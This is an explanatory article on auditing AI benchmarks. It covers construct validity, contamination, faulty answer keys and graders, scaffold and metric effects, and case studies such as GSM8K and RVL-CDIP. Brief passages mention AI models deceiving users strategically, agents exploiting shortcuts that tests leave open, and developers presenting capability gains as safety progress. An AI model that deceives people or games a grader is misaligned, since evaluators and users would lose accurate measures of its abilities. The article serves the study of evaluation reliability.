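# Independent auditing of AI benchmarks: design flaws, contamination and reporting

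## What a benchmark score claims and what an audit checks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item, and a model that gets 80 of 100 items right scores 80%. A benchmark audit examines the test itself, or a reported score, to find out whether scores support the conclusions people draw from them.

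The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove that held a levelling rod and gave surveyors a reference point for elevation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and reviews about 100 publications on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The reviewers, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, conclude that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they measure. Few critics want to abolish benchmarks. Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on the subject, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's profile *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

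### Who relies on the scores

AI laboratories promote new models with coding scores, and companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Rankings also directly affect a model's market value and drive the financial decisions of developers and investors, according to Stanford graduate student Sang Truong, cited in a Taiwanese news report (林, *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, 2026). Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that technology executives now recite their score on MMLU, a set of 14,042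 college-level multiple-choice questions, to shareholders.

Eriksson and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk (Article 51 and Annex XIII) and are relevant to the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems (Article 15). In the United States, NIST started a program in July 2026 that tests models on data they cannot have seen before. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* links the program to regulators' growing emphasis on independent testing.

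Safety teams inside AI companies run capability evaluations to judge whether a model could do dangerous things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Buyers lose money when a score is too high, but safety teams worry about scores that are too low, which can lead them to release a model whose abilities they have underestimated.

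### From item to claim

GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, is simple enough to show how a score is produced from start to finish. Its makers first chose an ability to measure, then selected questions that should require it. If the questions instead reward something else, such as skill at eliminating implausible options, the test lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Careful work at later steps cannot fix this problem.

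Responses are judged against an answer key, which holds a reference answer for each item. An item can be broken because the question has two defensible answers or because the key lists the wrong one. In tests of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools, the fault is often a requirement that the instructions omit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks such as building an operating-system kernel. If a task asks for a script without naming a file location, and the tests look for the script in one particular place, a competent agent can fail.

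The harness is the software that presents the items to the model, runs its responses and records scores. It wraps each question in a prompt and fixes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, which use four different prompts and three default temperatures. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread is not statistically significant, but a six-point gap between two rival models would look like a clear lead on a chart.

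How the harness connects to the model also affects the score. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models return errors or cut responses short, and in that experiment its harness counted the errors as wrong answers. MiniMax reported that its own model's score on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between two programming interfaces.

Unlike GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified requires a scaffold, the set of tools, prompts and control program that lets a model work on a task in several steps. The benchmark's 500 items are real problem reports from Python software projects, and the model has to repair the code. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold can move the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025. A score on such a test therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. The computer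 that runs the test can also affect the score. Anthropic notes that under strict memory limits, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

A grader then decides whether the response passes. The grader can be a program, a model or a person. GPQA-Diamond usually uses a few lines of code that search the response for a letter from A to D, SWE-bench Verified uses a suite of software tests, and other benchmarks use a second language model. Graders can fail a correct response (a false rejection) or pass a wrong or incomplete one (a false pass). Anthropic reports that in one airline-booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked the response as a failure.

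A metric then turns the individual verdicts into one number, and the choice of metric can change that number a lot. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts. Its pass@3, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Its pass^3, the chance that it succeeds all three times, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts, while pass^3 suits a company whose agent deals with customers directly.

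When the score is then published, the report may leave out the scaffold, the number of attempts, lower-scoring runs or the items the developer skipped. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of technical difficulties with the rest. A reader needs to know that before comparing the result with a score on all 500.

The last link is the claim about ability, which people often make without noticing that it is a further step. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider set of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim about usefulness at work goes further still. The *International AI Safety Report* describes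 an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) concludes that a score of 82% does not establish that an agent has 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has assessed how well the grading rules of several widely used benchmarks represent that capability.

A benchmark's ranking of models is often more reliable than the scores themselves. Hardt reports that the ranking of image-recognition models on ImageNet, the dominant benchmark of the 2010s, largely carried over to other datasets, but their accuracy figures did not. Even when the ranking is stable, the measured gaps between models can be wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services from benchmark scores, flagged six of its ten reference benchmarks for patterns consistent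 with prior exposure. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking (the rank correlation was 0.998) but halved the estimated relation between capability and price. Hardt also warns that rankings are less stable on benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding weak models can change the order of the top ones.

### Training data and test data

Another fault is contamination, in which a model is exposed to test items, their answers or close variants, usually before the test but sometimes during it.

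For decades, benchmark makers protected against contamination by splitting a dataset in two and publishing one part for training and the other for testing. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes how researchers train a model from scratch on the first part, then evaluate it on the second. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, the cardinal rule of experiments in language processing is that nobody may use the test data for any purpose before the final test. Practice was looser, since researchers put test sets online and evaluated on them repeatedly. But everyone knew what the training data were, because the benchmark's maker had fixed both parts.

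Developers now build a language model in stages and choose the data for each stage. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses to a smaller set of prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Test items can enter the training data at any stage, through web pages that reprint them, fine-tuning examples that resemble them, or reinforcement learning tasks from the same source.

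The benchmark's maker therefore controls the test data but no longer the training data. Hardt writes that evaluators "don't know and can't control what training data the model saw", so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared. Hardt proposes to even out the preparation by training every model on the same practice material just before the test. That works where the evaluator can train the model further, which an outsider often cannot do with a closed commercial system.

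### One score, four explanations

An invented example shows how much these faults can distort a score. A developer reports that its model scored 80% on a test of 100 bookkeeping questions. Each row of the table describes a different way the model could have got that score. The last column shows how many of 100 new questions of the same kind the model would answer correctly, with one attempt at each and a correct answer key.

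| What lies behind the score | How it comes to 80 | Right answers on 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Skill alone | The model answers 80 questions correctly, and the key is right throughout | 80 |
| Skill and a faulty key | The model answers 92 correctly, but the key is wrong on 12 of those, so the grader rejects them | 92 |
| Skill and prior exposure | The training data contained 50 of the questions with answers, and the model reproduces all 50; it solves 30 of the other 50 | 60 |
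| Skill and favourable settings | The model answers 68 correctly at the first attempt; the developer allows five attempts and counts any success, which adds 12 | 68 |

The usual margin of error does not reflect this, because it accounts only for chance in which questions ended up on the test. For 80 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The figures 60, 68 and 92 all fall outside it.

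A different check exposes each cause. An accountant who works through the questions by hand would find the 12 bad answer keys, new questions would reveal the prior exposure, and a rerun with one attempt per question would lower the fourth score to 68. In real tests these causes occur together, and a fault that lowers a score can hide one that raises it.

### What a benchmark audit examines

An audit can start with the test materials alone. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a checklist for each task. The auditor checks whether the reference answer is correct and complete, whether other valid answers exist, whether the reference solution matches the answer key, and whether the tests are too narrow or inconsistent with the problem statement. The auditor also reads the scoring code and the data files.

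Some audits examine a benchmark without testing any AI model on it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) did this by examining the scoring code of nine benchmarks. One of them, ComtradeBench, awarded points for the form of an answer and never compared the submitted values with the correct ones, so a well-formed answer with made-up values could score as high as a correct one.

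Other audits begin with a particular result. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines the record of a run to find out what shortcut the test left open, whether the agent used it, and whether the score still supports the claim about capability. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) recommends that evaluators judge how high a score is separately from how credible it is, since two models with similar scores may deserve different levels of confidence.

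Unlike an audit, an ordinary evaluation takes the test as given and measures how well a model performs on it. Terminology varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks that others call a benchmark. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union. The guidance treats red-teaming as a separate activity, in which testers attack an AI system to find its vulnerabilities. Red-teamers may not need fixed items or an answer key.

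An audit of a company examines the organization's conduct and the systems it operates. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms to undergo such audits regularly. A company could pass one and still advertise a score from a defective test, though a defective score does not by itself prove misconduct. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, offer a way for outsiders to check for inflated scores without access to training data, by comparing a model's results on different wordings of the same questions. They caution that a positive finding does not show that a named developer trained on the benchmark, and that a negative one does not rule out contamination.

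## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Construct validity is a concept from psychology. In 1955, L. J. Cronbach and P. E. Meehl described how to judge tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Mathematical reasoning and harmlessness are also such qualities, so a benchmark for either has to rely on indirect signs.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, such as reasoning ability, which a tester can only infer. Accuracy on the questions in one linear algebra textbook is a criterion. If a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer the textbook questions, which call for some of the same techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons as well as a human expert,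 because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly test. Validity is therefore a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, as Cronbach and Meehl argued when they wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

### The parts an auditor checks

An auditor looks for a stated definition of the ability, tasks that sample the whole of it, a metric that rises and falls with it, and a claim no wider than these allow. GPQA, the science test whose Diamond subset appeared above, shows how the last part can fail when the others are sound. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that people might base on a high score:

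- The model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the items, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, which supports this claim. Some subfields may still be missing.
- The model accurately answers graduate-level questions in specialized sciences. This claim drops the multiple-choice format and adds other fields, so it needs results from other kinds of test.
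- The model has general reasoning abilities that carry over beyond current human specialisms. A science quiz offers very little evidence for that.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces this framework to three questions for policymakers: what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its examples of claims that need checking include Anthropic's statement that Claude shows "graduate-level reasoning capabilities".

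Psychologists have names for two ways that tasks and metrics can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the test covers only part of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score on it does not predict how a model handles large ones. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the ability affects the score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of AI tools that raise people's marks by making their answers longer or more fluent.

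### Validity, reliability and correct items

A reliable test gives similar results when repeated. Low reliability adds random error to scores, much of which averages out with more items or more runs. Low validity produces systematic errors, as *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) explains, and repetition does not remove them.

A benchmark with correct items can still fail to measure what its name says. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the tube. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. An auditor who checked every label against the patient's diagnosis would have found nothing wrong, but the test poorly measured how well the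 model detected collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### The Oxford review

The broadest evidence on how common such weaknesses are comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review led by the Oxford Internet Institute. The team started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. The team then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to discard articles that did not introduce a benchmark or that required audio or video, which left 522. In a check on 50 articles, this filter kept eight of the nine that a human would have kept, and two that a human would have dropped.

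Twenty-nine experts read the remaining articles and accepted 445. A reviewer filled in a questionnaire on each article's phenomenon (the review's word for the ability or quality being tested), tasks, metric and claims. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many of the reported differences could be due to chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

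*Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the widely quoted result that around half of the benchmarks reviewed aimed to measure abstract ideas such as reasoning without clearly defining them. The figures in the review itself are milder. In it, 78.2% of the articles gave a definition, and 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested idea, meaning one with many possible definitions or no clear one. Benchmark makers can still define a contested word precisely, and some do.

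In the review's other result, 38.2% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Elsewhere in the review, 38.2% is the share that draws on human exams and other existing sources, while 42.6% reuse data from earlier benchmarks. If the second set of figures is right, the combined share is at least 42.6%, so the first figure is too low.

The reviewers also often disagreed with one another. Pairs of them independently coded 46 of the articles and gave the same answer 68% of the time on average. They agreed in only 54% of cases on whether an article defined its phenomenon at all, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. The estimate that about half of the definitions are contested is therefore rough.

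They agreed much more often (93%) on whether a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition. The answer was yes in 435 cases and no in 18. It seems that benchmark makers seldom overclaim in their own articles, and that the inflated claims Stanford HAI describes arise later, when companies use the scores to advertise their models. However, the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, as well as everything published since 2024.

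### Eight recommendations, tried on GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist, and applied them to GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that many developers have used to test mathematical reasoning.

| Recommendation | What the maker should do | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a working definition, say what it excludes, and measure sub-skills separately | Defines its scope clearly, but does not separate reading from logic |
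| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated demands, such as a difficult answer format | The makers gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample the full range of tasks, check the items, and vary their wording | Varied and human-checked items, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Document what comes from older datasets and compare the results | All items are new |
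| Prepare for contamination | Test for prior exposure and hold some items back | Needs held-back items and a marker string that would reveal copies |
| Use statistical methods | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Large sample, with several runs and standard deviations |
| Conduct an error analysis | Sort failures by cause and look for causes unrelated to the phenomenon | None by the makers, though later researchers supplied some |
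| Justify construct validity | Explain why the tasks and metric fit the definition, and compare with similar tests | Compares itself with other sets of maths problems, but says little about how these relate to logical reasoning in general |

Some of the advice covers problems with no perfect solution. When experts cannot agree on what a word such as "reasoning" means, a benchmark's maker can at least state what does not count, such as repeating a memorized answer. When a test needs a strict answer format, the maker can test formatting separately or allow retries. The team does not expect any benchmark to satisfy the whole checklist, and suggests that makers publish their completed copy with a reason for each item they skipped.

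Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but see a difficulty in inferring "logical reasoning" from that performance.

### What GSM8K scores reflect

The paper that introduced GSM8K attributes the benchmark's difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so a wrong answer can have at least three causes. The standard metric compares only the final number with the answer key, so it does not show which one was responsible.

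How a tester words the prompt changes which skill matters most. *Chain of Draft* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 53.3% when it had to answer immediately and 95.4% when it could write out its working first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 64.6% to 95.8%. Since GPT-4o gained 42 points on the same problems, it would be wrong to treat its lower score as its level of mathematical reasoning.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, took the problems apart to find out where the points go. In one of them, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers posed it in four ways:

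1. The original question, to which the answer is 10.
2. Arithmetic only: the model has to work out 12 × (50/60).
3. Formulation with numbers: the model reads the story and writes the expression 12 × (50/60), without calculating it.
4. Formulation with symbols: Weng earns x dollars an hour and works for y minutes, and the model has to write x × (y/60).

The researchers tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on these versions. Without written working, the models made fewer mistakes in formulating the expression than in calculating it. Letting four of them write out their working raised accuracy by an average of 62.8 percentage points on the original questions and 58.7 on the arithmetic version, but only 6.7 on the symbolic version. Low scores without working therefore came mostly from calculation errors, but the models also made mistakes in formulation. Without working, the largest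 model, Qwen2.5 32B, got 76.8% of the symbolic questions right.

This experiment separates arithmetic from reading and reasoning, but it doesn't separate those two from each other, because turning a story into an expression takes both. To separate them, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this for other tests. Its method, ADeLe, rates 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 19 scales, which include verbal comprehension, quantitative reasoning and how easily a model could guess the answer. GPT-4o assigns the ratings, which have an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters. An auditor can use these ratings to see whether a "reasoning" benchmark mostly requires knowledge, or whether its hard items are simply longer.

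### Safety benchmarks and disputed words

People agree on what counts as a correct answer in GSM8K, but in a benchmark for "harmlessness" that depends on how the term is defined. Bean and colleagues name it as a typical contested concept. Suppose a parent asks a model how many painkiller tablets would endanger a child. One benchmark maker might count any answer that states the dose as harmful because someone could misuse it, while another might count a refusal as harmful because the parent may need to know whether to call a doctor. The same response would then pass one test and fail the other, even if each maker applied their own definition without error.

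Eriksson and colleagues describe a study of four fairness benchmarks (StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and WinoGender) whose makers had not defined terms such as "stereotypes" or "offensive language". According to *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), such problems arise because makers go directly from a vague idea to instructions that ask crowdworkers to label a response as stereotyping or not, without first defining stereotyping. Each worker then has to use their own definition. If the maker writes one beforehand, critics can dispute the definition and the labels separately.

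Safety scores can also reflect something other than safety. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, who found that many widely used safety benchmarks, including ETHICS and TruthfulQA, correlate highly with general capability. A developer could therefore present a gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and others call "safetywashing". The correlation alone does not prove that a test is invalid, because a more capable model may in fact be more truthful. But Ren and others warn that safety scores can rise while serious biases persist, and in that case the score does not measure what buyers and regulators think it does.

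Researchers who test for dangerous behaviour can also mistake one behaviour for another. A model that tells a user something false may be strategically deceiving the user or just flattering them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric that rates a study's construct validity as reasonable, to be read with caution, or insufficient. For the top rating, the evaluation must distinguish strategic deception from flattery, and its authors must address simpler explanations, such as memorization or plain obedience to instructions.

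### How an auditor tests validity

Error analysis requires little more than the model's responses. The auditor reads a sample of the failures and sorts them by cause. If most of them show a lack of the named ability, that is evidence that the test measures it. If most have another cause, the auditor has found a confounder. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of a logic puzzle whose answer must follow a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is. The auditor should also examine correct answers, since the X-ray model's fault lay in the answers it got right.

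Perturbation means changing a feature that should not matter and running the test again. In a word problem, the auditor can change the characters' names or rephrase a sentence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) notes that several studies found large shifts in scores after such changes. A drop in score suggests that the model relied on surface features of the question.

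Auditors can find it hard to be sure that a changed feature is irrelevant. The Oxford press release mentions models that do well on school maths questions but fail when the numbers or wording change slightly, and suggests that they may have memorized patterns. Cheng and colleagues argue that the drop may instead reflect calculation errors, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. An auditor can check by giving the model the new calculations without the story. If it gets those right and still fails the word problem, poor arithmetic is not the cause.

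A third kind of evidence comes from comparing benchmark scores with outside measures. Scores should correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). They should also predict something people care about, such as how well a model does a job (predictive validity). These comparisons can mislead when tests differ in their mix of easy and hard questions. ADeLe's developers calculate that adding copies of the hardest questions to a natural-science set would lower Llama 3.1 405B's score from 62% to below 40%. They therefore estimate the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, which adding those copies would not change.

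### Whether a crude test can still rank models

Some measurement experts consider much of this unnecessary. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, Lissitz and Samuelsen, two specialists in educational testing, judge a test by its usefulness for a purpose. If Olympiad scores reliably predict college algebra scores, people can use them for that prediction even if nobody can say whether they reflect "reasoning" or "pattern recognition". The stable rankings on ImageNet also support this view, and Salaudeen and colleagues add that training methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too.

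This is a good argument for someone choosing between models, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a single model is too dangerous to release, because that depends on how capable the model is, not how it ranks. Nor does it show that the test ranks models by the ability in its name. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a vocabulary quiz and a maths test might well produce the same order. Kearns found this pattern in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Using a standard statistical method from psychology to identify the abilities behind the scores, Kearns found one dominant factor that appeared to be a stand-in for model size. The factor disappeared in a second statistical model that treats size separately. That model's estimates also predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than those of an existing method that works from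 a statistical summary of earlier benchmark scores.

Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence that any of them measures what its name says. A better test would take models of similar size and check whether a maths benchmark ranks them in the same order as accountants who grade their bookkeeping. If it does and a vocabulary quiz does not, the maths benchmark measures something specific and useful. If the quiz predicts the accountants' grades equally well, the maths benchmark may still help a buyer, but its name is misleading. Benchmark makers rarely collect such evidence. The coders in the Oxford review recorded only 23 cases in which the authors compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, and 119 in which they considered the benchmark realistic in itself.

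## Faulty questions, answer keys and graders

A benchmark can measure the right ability and still contain faulty items. An error in the answer key, a missing file or one bad line of scoring code can cause a correct response to be marked wrong, or a wrong one to be marked correct. Experts who rechecked MMLU questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. Some mistakes are trivial. For one question, the source gives B as the answer, but MMLU's key gives C.

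### Where the fault lies

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* presents Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), an AI agent that searches benchmarks for faulty tasks. Its developers sort faults by the part of the task that contains them:

| Location | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt is ambiguous, misleading or incomplete | The prompt says "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a second field that the prompt never names |
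| Environment | The computer on which the agent works lacks something the task needs | The prompt tells the agent to look through a project's history with a program called git, but the computer has neither git nor the history |
| Evaluation | The answer key is wrong, or the grader is too strict, too lenient or checks the wrong thing | The grader expects output that ends with a line break, and rejects the same output without one |

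A multiple-choice question has almost no environment that could go wrong. About two-thirds of the major faults that ABA found in maths and science benchmarks were in the instructions. In safety and information-retrieval benchmarks, more than half were in the evaluation. Answers to these tasks often have several parts, so benchmark makers rely on complicated scoring rules or on a second language model as the judge.

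Some faults show up only when an auditor compares a task's instructions with its reference solution or grading script. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. In one task, the instructions name a data file called ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. In another, the agent has to list drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure with letters and symbols, but the grading script searches the list for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that follows the instructions is likely to fail both tasks. Several rounds of human review had missed these faults. Tu, Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark makers become attached to their own solution and forget that its details are not obvious to others.

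### False rejections and false passes

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask a model to apply written rules to a case, such as a tax return or an equipment budget. One of them is the numeric part of SARA, a tax test in the LegalBench collection. In one of its 96 cases, the reference answer is $259,487, and a model answered $259,487.13. The scoring program deletes the decimal point before parsing the number, so it parsed the answer as $25,948,713 and rejected it.

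The same program has a second fault. It accepts an amount p when |p/(r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1, where r is the reference answer. For large amounts, this allows an error of about 10%. But when r is 0, p must lie between 0.09 and 0.11, so the program rejects a correct answer of 0. Xiao and Cai repaired both faults and rescored the same responses from three models. The number of accepted answers for each model rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

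The audit also found graders that allow false passes. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, the agent must tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. The grader checks only for the totals, so a reply that gets every budget decision wrong receives full credit. In a scheduling task from WorkArena++, another workplace benchmark, the instructions allow a gap of at most one hour between requests, but the grader accepts gaps of up to 24 hours. Xiao and Cai wrote the faulty replies and schedules themselves, so their results show that false passes can happen but not how often agents get them. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also reported serious weaknesses in eight agent benchmarks.

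Every grader also needs a rule for responses it cannot parse. If a model never names an option, the grader might count the answer as wrong, guess, or pick the first letter it finds. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing this rule alone shifted accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on identical responses. Accuracy did not change for three models that always gave a clear letter, so a developer who tests only models like these will not notice the problem.

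Omitted answers can also distort scores. The official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a test of questions about policy documents, skips any question that has no prediction in the results file. Google's Gemma 4 31B attempted 285 questions, but 53 of its responses produced no usable entry. The program scored the other 232 and gave the model 58.0%. When Xiao and Cai counted the missing entries as zero, the score fell to 47.2%.

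### The arithmetic of a wrong answer key

A short formula describes how wrong keys affect a score. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and q the chance that its response matches a wrong key. The observed score S is

S = (1 − e)a + eq

The first term is the credit the model earns on sound items. The second is the credit it gets for agreeing with a mistake.

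Suppose that 8% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and that a model answers 98% of the correctly keyed questions correctly and matches the wrong keys 5% of the time. Its score is 0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.9056, or 90.6%, and about four-fifths of its recorded mistakes are on questions with wrong keys. A weaker model that answered 60% of the correctly keyed questions correctly, and matched the wrong keys at the same rate, would score 55.6%. Only about a sixth of its recorded mistakes would be on questions with wrong keys. Wrong keys therefore account for a growing share of recorded mistakes as models improve.

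An auditor who knows e and can estimate q can also work backwards, since a = (S − eq)/(1 − e).

If q, the rate at which a model matches wrong keys, is the same for every model, wrong keys shrink the gaps between models but don't change their ranking. With 8% of keys wrong, two models with accuracies of 98% and 96% on sound items would be 1.84 points apart instead of 2. But q can be higher for a model that learned from data containing the same mistakes as the key. If the 96% model matched wrong keys 60% of the time for this reason, it would score 0.92 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.60, or 93.1%, and overtake the better model.

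### Relabelling by hand

The most thorough way to find errors in an answer key is to have people check every item. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) did this for RVL-CDIP, a standard test of document classification. The test has 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and a model has to sort them into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice.

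The original makers never published definitions of the categories, so the auditors read 1,000 pages from each category and wrote their own criteria. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages. Each volunteer received batches of 1,000 pages from a single category and judged whether each page met the criteria, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure", along with a sample of the "yes" answers, and revised the criteria when new borderline cases turned up.

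Of the 40,000 pages in the test set, 4,719 (11.8%) had a wrong or unsure label:

| Finding | Test pages |
|---|---|
| Another category is correct | 1,166 |
| No category fits | 2,511 |
| More than one category fits | 640 |
| Reviewers could not settle the label | 402 |

Across the whole collection, the error rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters.

The rate for letters depends partly on how the auditors distinguished letters from memos. Most of the letters they relabelled became memos, and they note in their criteria that the boundary between the two is often unclear. On a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, the annotators' agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement, but the labels of individual pages could still be disputed.

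Checking everything may also be more than most audits need. An earlier study by the same team checked a sample of 16,000 training pages and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, not counting pages that fit several categories. The full review of the training pages put it at 9.0%, less than a percentage point higher. Larson and Leach suggest, though, that people who review a whole category notice patterns they would miss in a sample, such as press releases scattered across two categories.

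The audit also contains a real example of a high q. LayoutLLM has the best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP, 98.8%, which means its answers differed from the labels on only 480 of the 40,000 test pages. But 3,677 of those test pages belong in a category other than the labelled one, or in none. LayoutLLM must therefore have reproduced the faulty label on at least 3,197 of them, or 87%.

Larson and Leach observed the same behaviour directly in LayoutLMv3, which they trained on the original labels. On the 1,166 pages with a corrected category, it predicted the old, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the correct one 15.7% of the time. When they scored 25 models against the corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 and Donut, which had done best on the original labels, lost 0.2 and 0.3 points, while all the others gained.

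### Why automated label checks miss systematic errors

Two years of volunteer labour is a lot, but software can look for wrong labels automatically. A common method, confident learning, trains a model on the existing labels and uses it to estimate the probability that each page belongs to each category. If a page's assigned category gets a low probability, the software flags the label as a possible error.

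This works for occasional mistakes. If a volunteer labels one resume as an invoice, a model trained on thousands of correctly labelled resumes will predict "resume". It works poorly when the same mistake recurs, because the model learns the mistake as a rule. In RVL-CDIP, 83.9% of the relabelled letters were really memos, and 86.7% of the relabelled invoices were really budgets. Larson and Leach found that a model trained on such labels assigns high confidence to the wrong ones.

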